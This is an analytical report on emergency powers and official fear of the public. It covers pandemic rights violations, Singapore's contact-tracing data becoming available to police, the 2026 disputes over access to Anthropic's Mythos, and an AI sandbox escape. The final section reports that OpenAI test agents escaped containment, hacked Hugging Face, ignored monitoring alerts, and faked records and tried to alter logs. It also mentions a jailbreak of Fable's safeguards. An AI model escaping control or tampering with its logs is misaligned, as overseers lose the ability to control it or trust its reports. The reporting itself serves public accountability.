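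Leaders who could already rule by decree often did not declare an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead, and India's government locked down the whole country by executive order without involving parliament. A count of declared emergencies therefore misses much of the use of emergency power.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to act against journalists. They counted 132 such acts, including arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". The wording of constitutions did seem to matter in autocracies. Of those with generous emergency powers, 52% arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with limited ones.

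Some leaders used too little power, which the legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele called "executive underreach". They gave Trump and President Bolsonaro of Brazil as examples. During the pandemic, leaders made both of the opposite errors that the theory of elite panic describes, and sometimes one leader made both.

### What governments did with their powers

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) studied what governments did, whether or not they had declared an emergency. Using the methods of the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, trained assistants checked the responses of 144 governments from 11 March to 10 December 2020 against standards that the researchers drew from the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights. A restriction counted as a violation only if it was clearly disproportionate, unnecessary or discriminatory,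 so an ordinary lockdown or a postponed election did not count.

| Violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abuse by police or soldiers enforcing the rules | 6 |

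Only 14 countries had no violations. The figure for the media probably includes some restrictions unrelated to the pandemic, because the assistants could not always separate new restrictions from old ones and so judged press freedom in general for some questions.

Different kinds of violation were only weakly correlated. The strongest correlation, between official disinformation and media restrictions, was less than 0.3. If fear of the public were behind all the violations, one might expect the same governments to mislead people, silence journalists and send in violent police. The weak correlations do not rule out elite panic, since frightened officials in different countries may respond differently, but they are evidence against a single syndrome in which fear leads governments to do all three. Governments also did not commit more violations after a quarter with more deaths, so a worsening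 epidemic does not explain the violations either.

Leaders often defended harsh measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's overall score for violations and its reported deaths, after allowing for the age of the population, health spending, the level of democracy and other differences. But the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a country with the average score of 0.20 having anywhere from about 26% fewer quarterly deaths to 17% more than a country with no violations. The study therefore doesn't support the leaders' claim, but it doesn't rule out that some violations saved lives.

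Countries where police enforced the rules violently had more COVID-19 deaths, which could mean that violence provoked defiance, or that police became violent where people were already defying the rules. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths. Edgell and colleagues suspect that these governments hid some deaths, but the pattern also appeared in excess deaths, which compare all deaths with the number in previous years and are harder to hide. The excess death figures covered only 63 of the countries, and none in sub-Saharan Africa.

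### Emergencies and the decline of democracy

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate depends on choices of data or method. The increase is also relative, so if 2% of democracies began to decline in a year without a state of emergency, a 75% increase would raise that to 3.5%.

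It is hard to say how much of this the emergencies caused. A coup attempt or an economic collapse can lead to both an emergency and a decline in democracy. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may also declare an emergency as a step toward doing so. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development, inequality and other factors, but statistical controls cannot capture a leader's intentions. In the earlier paper, they called emergencies a "potential symptom" of an ailing democracy. In an article for a general audience, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they wrote that emergencies "coincide" with decline, and that democracy went on to collapse in 86% of the cases where the two coincided.

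The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how this happens. It covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all long-standing democracies that later declined. Because the study selected countries where democracy had declined, it cannot show how often an emergency does harm. It acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

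Turkey's government used the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. From 2015, Hungary declared a series of emergencies over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine, and its government often gained powers that had little to do with the crisis. In South Korea, President Yoon's declaration of martial law in December 2024 failed within a night, after crowds gathered and parliamentary staff resisted. Deliberate use of a crisis explains events in Hungary and Turkey much better than fear of public panic does.

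### Singapore's tracing data and the police

TraceTogether shows how a tool can come to be used beyond its original purpose without anyone planning it. Singapore launched it in 2020 as a phone app and later added a small portable token. Both used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, but did not record location. The encrypted records stayed on the device for 25 days. If health officials were tracing a user, that user could upload the records. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data would be "purely for contact tracing. Period" (quoted in Vulcan Post, 2021).

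The promise was wrong, because section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets police demand any data for a criminal investigation. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC," Balakrishnan (2021) told Parliament in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*. According to Mothership (2021), he learned of the problem in late October 2020, when a member of the public asked him about murder cases. His staff then told him that police had already requested the data once. An AI company that promises to use customers' conversations only to investigate a cyberattack could make the same mistake, since its promise would not bind the police.

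The government did not tell the public about the police power until 4 January 2021, when it answered a question that a member of Parliament had submitted a month earlier. The delay helped the government, which had said it would not move to the next stage of reopening until at least 70% of people had signed up. Opposition leader Singh (2021) told Parliament that sign-ups had been around 50% in early December and had reportedly reached 70% on 21 December, two weeks before the disclosure. If ministers feared that people would abandon the app, they had a reason to wait. Balakrishnan said they had been debating whether to exempt the data from the police power, and that he had always intended to correct his statement. Without records of those discussions, it is impossible to tell whether fear of the public played a part.

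If ministers did fear a mass departure, they were wrong. In the month after the disclosure, about 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined. By the end of April, 92% of the population over the age of six had signed up, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave (Balakrishnan, 2021, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*). These figures probably overstate trust, because people wanted the country to reopen and, as members of Parliament pointed out, they could install the app and then stop it from working.

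In February 2021 Singapore's Parliament limited police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The digital ministry MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that officials who misused the data could be jailed for two years. The police had requested the data once, while investigating a murder in May 2020. The request produced nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app, as Tan (2021) told Parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. The police had made no further request by April 2022, according to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022).

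The government eventually shut the system down, as it had promised. By 1 February 2024 it had deleted all the data except those from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence (MDDI, 2024, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*). The programme cost about 180 million Singapore dollars, but because of the deletion nobody can now properly measure what it achieved. When a member of Parliament asked how many cases the tool had found, the health ministry replied that it no longer had detailed records (MOH, 2026, *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing*).

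The powers to restrict daily life lasted longer than the app. Singapore never declared a public health emergency over COVID-19. It closed businesses and limited gatherings under a temporary law, and its ministers asked Parliament for one-year extensions of these powers in 2022 and 2023. In March 2024, a month before the powers would have expired, the health minister asked Parliament to move many of them into permanent law (Ong, 2024, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*), and Parliament did. A minister can now use them after declaring a "public health threat", which requires a less severe outbreak than an emergency does. Each declaration lasts up to 90 days. The minister can extend it, but Parliament can annul it.

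The bill that kept Singapore's emergency powers for future use also repealed the 2021 limits on police use of tracing data. Ong argued that the limits were no longer needed now that the data was gone, and that technology would have changed by the next pandemic. He said the government would return to Parliament for new safeguards "if necessary". Unless it does, police could presumably use their ordinary powers on any data a new tracing tool collects.

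### Strict limits or trust in the executive

Lawyers were arguing about the ratchet long before the pandemic. After September 11, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman warned that each new terrorist attack could bring more repressive laws (Ackerman, *The Emergency Constitution*, 2004). He proposed making emergency powers harder to renew each time. Under the plan he described in The American Prospect, a president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority of both houses could then extend the powers for two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

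The American national emergency over COVID-19 lasted from March 2020 to April 2023. Under Ackerman's timetable, it would have needed 80% support in both houses by late September 2020, and again every two months after that. It would almost certainly have ended early, since the Senate voted by 48 to 47 in March 2022 to end it. But slightly more than a fifth of either house could have ended it in the autumn of 2020, just before the country's deadliest winter of the pandemic. The immediate effect would mostly have been to end waivers of health care rules, because the lockdowns were ordered by state governors. Ackerman designed his scheme with terrorism in mind and said he had no stake in the exact numbers. For a pandemic, the thresholds would probably have to rise more slowly.

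High voting thresholds also do little to restrain a government with enough seats. Singapore's ruling party held 83 of the 93 elected seats in Parliament. Hungary's governing coalition held two-thirds, which would have met Ackerman's 60% threshold but not his 70% one. But two-thirds was enough to amend the constitution, and the government repeatedly rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions.

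Leaders can also get round strict rules on declaring emergencies by using decrees or breaking the law. During the pandemic, governments with strong decree powers often avoided declaring an emergency, so tougher rules on declarations might push more of them towards decrees. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions.

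Even so, an expiry date is worth having. Ministers in Singapore had to return to Parliament each year to justify keeping their powers, while 51 governments in the V-Dem study took emergency measures with no end date. The case for similar limits on emergency powers for AI depends partly on how long an AI emergency would last.

Two other law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, think the danger is exaggerated. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argue that constitutional limits should relax in an emergency. They reject the ratchet argument because they see no convincing reason why governments would be unable to give powers back, and add that a lasting change may be an improvement. They also reject the claim that fear makes policy worse, arguing that it can distort judgement but can also make people pay attention and act. They doubt that strict enforcement by courts would correct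 the distortions.

Much of the pandemic evidence counts against a ratchet, in which emergency powers outlast the emergency. Violations of democratic standards decreased in 55 countries between the spring and the last months of 2020 and increased in only 14. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* found that 83 countries had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier, and that courts and parliaments in many democracies had forced governments to weaken their measures. Italy, the first country to declare an emergency, ended it in March 2022. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired the same month.

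The disruption to elections was also mostly temporary. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. Every democracy that postponed a vote in the first eight months of 2020 agreed on a new date.

Bjørnskov and Voigt are less reassured by the courts. Judges did restrain governments, but the dozens of cases they heard in some countries also show how often governments had gone too far. The ratchet in Hungary is easy to explain, because a government that controls the renewal of its own powers has little reason to let them lapse. Singapore is harder to classify. Its officials reviewed the pandemic, decided that the powers had been useful and kept them available, with some parliamentary control. Posner and Vermeule could reasonably call that learning, though it leaves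 ministers with permanent powers that they lacked in 2019.

The evidence on outcomes gives weaker support for trusting the executive. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found in *Emergencies* that more people died in natural disasters where constitutions gave governments greater emergency powers, even after allowing for how many people each disaster affected. They suspect that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. The higher death tolls could also reflect poorer rescue services in those countries. Given this result and the lack of any clear health benefit from violations during COVID-19, there is little reason to assume that governments with more freedom to act will save more lives.

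Posner and Vermeule are more persuasive about fear of the threat itself. Fear of the virus led many Americans to stay at home before anyone ordered them to, which probably saved lives. But their argument does not cover officials' fear of the public's reaction. If de Blasio and Trump sincerely wanted to avoid panic, they were trying to suppress a fear that would have made people safer.

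## Claude Mythos in 2026: who gets a powerful model

In the spring of 2026, American officials spoke openly about the dangers of Claude Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, and argued over who should have it. During the pandemic, by contrast, some leaders had played down the danger to keep people calm. Mythos could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, so it could help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Access was therefore a kind of protection, as antibiotics were in 2001, and some organisations got it months before others.

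The Federal Reserve, which had helped raise the alarm, was among those that waited longest for this protection, and there were good reasons to start with a small group. Both points count against the view that the government and a few large companies hoarded the protection, though some evidence from late April supports it.

### The release of 7 April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated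 tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to the model so they could fix their software first. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

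Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that already had a fix. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had found. Details of an unfixed flaw would mainly have helped attackers, whereas residents at Fukushima could have used the forecasts that officials withheld.

The limits on access failed on the first day. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission.

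Also on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many of them were already in Washington for another meeting, which made the summons a little less dramatic than it sounds. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems.

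Reporters learned of the meeting two days later. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then confirmed it on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) describes. He said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand.

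The bankers did not sound panicked on calls with investors that month. The head of BNY Mellon called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", and JPMorgan's finance chief said the bank had been dealing with such risks for a long time (S&P Global (2026)).

### A blacklisted company that agencies wanted

When Mythos appeared, the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. The label had previously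 gone to foreign companies suspected of helping spies, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, but in April a federal appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that there were two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

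Agencies wanted Mythos anyway. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications, was using it in April. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quoted an official as saying that "every agency except War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted to use Anthropic's models. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held talks at the White House, which both sides described warmly. By the end of the month officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get round the designation. One source in Axios' *Scoop* called it a way to "save face and bring em back in".

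### The White House objects

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have raised the total from roughly 50 to 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official confirmed this the same night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

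Officials opposed wider access for two reasons. They worried that more users would mean more chances of misuse, and the intrusion on the first day gave them some grounds for worry. They also thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

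An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to say so, and it was considering raising money partly to run Mythos at a larger scale. But on 2 June it gave about 150 more organisations access, twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Also in June, it released a model built on Mythos to the general public. Unless a lot of new capacity arrived in the intervening five weeks, the shortage in April cannot have been severe.

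The second reason is the best evidence of hoarding. Officials who gave it were weighing other organisations' security against their own access, and the government wanted Mythos for more than protection. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) points out that intelligence and military hackers can use such models to attack more quickly. An agency that breaks into foreign networks is even worse off when their owners repair them. None of the officials quoted gave that as a reason, though, and the opposition did not last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the June expansion followed several weeks of close work with the government and others.

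### Who waited

The table shows when some organisations had access to Mythos Preview.

| Organisation | Access |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other named partners | By 7 April |
| National Security Agency | By 21 April |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and BNY Mellon | By early May |
| About 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare | From 2 June, once they met security requirements |
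| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | June |
| Eurozone banks | None yet on 8 May |
| British banks | Not yet arranged at the end of May |
| Federal Reserve | Still asking on 15 July |

CISA was not in the first group to get the model, even though it helps protect American banks, power stations and government networks from hackers. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, though it was unclear whether the turmoil there had slowed its request. When CISA did get the model, the White House had still not told the agency how to use it. By early July, CISA was scanning the government's own code and had found many flaws.

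The Federal Reserve waited longer, although Powell, then its chair, had helped warn the banks in April. His successor, Kevin Warsh, told a Senate committee on 15 July that he was still seeking access for the Fed and other institutions. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) quotes his testimony: "We are not the deciders as to who has access." A week later, it was still unclear whether the Fed had the model.

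These delays are evidence against deliberate hoarding by the government. Officials who wanted to keep the protection for themselves would surely have supplied the central bank and the main cyber-defence agency early. Confusion over who was in charge explains the delays better. Anthropic chose the first users, the White House objected to some of the next ones, and the national cyber director was among those negotiating for civilian agencies. As in 2001, being close to the decision-makers helped. JPMorgan got access as a launch partner, but the institution that oversees it had to request access.

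Banks abroad had to rely on promises of access. On 16 April Anthropic's head for Britain and northern Europe said British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks had not yet worked out access. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes him warning that a single national approach could not work because the risks spread easily between countries.

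Small American banks faced obstacles besides getting permission to use Mythos. It cost five times as much as Anthropic's best public model, and one person told Reuters, in *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), that smaller banks lacked the processing power to use it. The large banks shared what they found rather than hoarding it, but a small bank with its own old software would still not know what was wrong with it.

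### How much waiting mattered

Unlike an antibiotic, which protects only the person who takes it, Mythos could also protect people without access to it, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Glasswing's first members were mostly companies whose software many others use, so much of the benefit could reach people outside the project. Anthropic chose the June group in a similar way. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

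This argument does not cover software that an organisation writes for itself. An update to a web browser would not repair the Fed's own programs, and many banks run systems that are decades old. Waiting was riskier for these organisations than for a household or small business that installs updates automatically.

There is little evidence that the delay caused harm. Press reports described the Fed as vulnerable but did not report a breach there. Attacks by people using AI rose sharply in the autumn, but blaming some of them on the slow spread of Mythos would require evidence that organisations with early access suffered less than similar ones without it. That comparison would be difficult because an intruder may stay hidden for months and Anthropic has not published a full list of members. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the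 company declined to name the organisations it admitted in June. Patients therefore could not find out whether their hospital had the model, though publishing the list might also have helped attackers identify organisations that lacked it.

### The shutdown in June

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected users Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to block Mythos's hacking abilities. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, the company switched both models off for everyone.

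The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had just lost its best product, so its account may not be impartial. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon, a Glasswing partner, and other companies had warned about jailbreaks.

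The order probably did less damage to defenders than the headlines suggested, because it did not cover Mythos Preview, the version that most Glasswing members had been using. It still interrupted security companies that had begun testing the newer models. Neil Chilson, a former government technologist, worried about the longer term. He told Bloomberg (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*) that companies would spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of building better tools.

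On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access. Foreign organisations remained excluded, so the government was directly rationing the model by nationality until it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

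According to DW, Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also strengthened Fable's safeguards, and requests that trigger them go to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Crosman, 2026, in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*).

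These safeguards affect privacy as well as access. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. That is a sensible precaution, but police could presumably demand the data while it exists, as Singapore's police could demand contact-tracing records.

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the shutdown was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. The quarrel with the Pentagon and the lack of similar controls on GPT-5.5 make the first explanation believable. But the government was also tightening control over Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI needed clearance for a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and received it on the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. Under either explanation, officials were reacting to the model or the company, not trying to control how the public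 behaved.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile. Within ten weeks, officials sought the model for themselves, objected to its wider use, accepted a larger expansion, shut down its successor and then restored it.

By the autumn, access worked more like a licence. On 6 October Anthropic set up three levels of access to its advanced hacking capabilities. Security professionals could apply for these, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of them. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to the public, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An application process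 is fairer than an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### A head start for defenders or "fear tactics"

Anthropic defended the limited release by arguing that other companies would soon have similar models and might release them without safeguards. Defenders therefore had a short time to find and fix flaws before attackers could find them as easily. In June, Anthropic expected many competitors to catch up within 6 to 12 months. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed on launch day that the release should be limited, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

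The early results support the argument for starting with a small group. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious, and Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. Banks were making repairs in days that had once taken weeks, and some expected to take systems offline more often. Even CrowdStrike, a security company, spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before looking for flaws. A larger first group might have produced more reports than anyone could handle.

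The same argument also limits how long a head start should stay exclusive. If attackers will have similar tools within a year, a water company loses much of its time to prepare with every month it waits. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need access to such tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos after the June expansion. The White House's security objection in April was reasonable for organisations that could not keep the model safe, but much weaker for a competent hospital supplier or power company. Anthropic addressed it in June by setting security requirements for new members.

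Some officials thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for its own benefit. One told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics", that it was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and that this was working. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking favourable regulation through "fear-mongering". After the June shutdown, Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said of the company's publicity that if you keep describing a product as a munition, a government eventually "takes you at your word".

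The warnings probably did help Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, but by mid-April it was in friendly talks at the White House. The danger was also real. CISA found many flaws when it tried the model on government code, NSA analysts were reportedly impressed, and a senior bank regulator told Reuters that Mythos was as powerful as expected. In tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

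The dispute reverses the usual story of elite panic, in which officials fear the public and hide the danger. Here a company told officials and the public about a danger, and some officials complained that the company was frightening people in government. On 28 April, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) also passed the information on in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that explained Mythos and Project Glasswing and was marked as free to share.

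No official quoted in the coverage of Mythos cited fear of riots, looting or public panic. People who knew about the April meeting said Powell's presence signalled concern about the whole financial system. When Warsh discussed AI risks in November, he mentioned "bad actors" and critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Bessent and Powell may have discussed with the bankers in private how customers would react, but there is no public record of what they said.

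The concern about payments comes closest to a fear of the public. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. An official who expected people to withdraw cash during such an outage would not be relying on a disaster myth.

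## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who was told and when

A month after a government order led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, OpenAI models left their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company took about a week to find out, so this was a loss of control, though the damage was limited. The incident was more serious than the Anthropic case, but the federal government mostly watched.

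OpenAI told the public the day after it found that its models were connected to the break-in, and there is no sign that anyone kept quiet for fear of panic. But the company controlled most of the information that came out afterwards, and its first statement left out warnings that its staff had seen weeks earlier.

### Eight weeks from first sign to disclosure

Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

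| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an AI agent exchanging messages with others, and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline; hacking tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
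| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not yet know whose model was behind the attack or whether the attacker had reached customers' data, and advised users to change their access tokens, which work like passwords. The disclosure showed that a warning can be useful before the facts are complete. In 2011, by contrast, Japanese agencies withheld their radiation forecasts partly because the forecasts were incomplete.

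Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI later admitted the company to its programme for trusted security users.

OpenAI's silence before 20 July looks like a failure to understand what was happening. According to its August report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how much the agents were communicating. This is the company's own account, and the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine how well it had responded. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

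In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a more flattering impression. It said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was true of the alert on 19 July. But Hugging Face had already stopped and announced the break-in by then, and the statement did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July.

Accounts also differ on when the companies first made contact. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeats a Reuters report that the companies had no contact until 20 July. OpenAI says it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Both accounts could be right if Reuters' sources meant only contact about OpenAI's role in the breach.

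### What the government knew and did

Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the attack, according to the Reuters report. After OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

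It is less clear what OpenAI told the authorities. For *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) asked the FBI whether the company had informed federal authorities, and the bureau declined to comment. This is weak evidence either way, since investigators often refuse to discuss cases. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But in a letter of 2 September, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's written answers to him had not named any agency.

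No government appears to have used emergency powers, and state officials relied on ordinary legal tools. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test. Alabama sent a subpoena later that month, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the hacking and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

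The response was very different in June, although the jailbreak that led to Anthropic's shutdown was, by the company's account, minor. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic may explain some of the difference. An emergency order would also have had less effect in July. The public was using Anthropic's Fable 5 when the June order came, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face was over before officials knew who had caused it, and OpenAI had never planned to release the research model.

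### Why no American law required disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), explains that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define such incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no such harm occurred at Hugging Face.

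The remaining category covers deception and does not require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make its models deceive anyone.

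On 10 August a California emergency official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Sixteen days later, outside investigators revealed that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs. That makes it harder to argue there was no deception, although the state could still say the event did not show a high enough risk of catastrophe.

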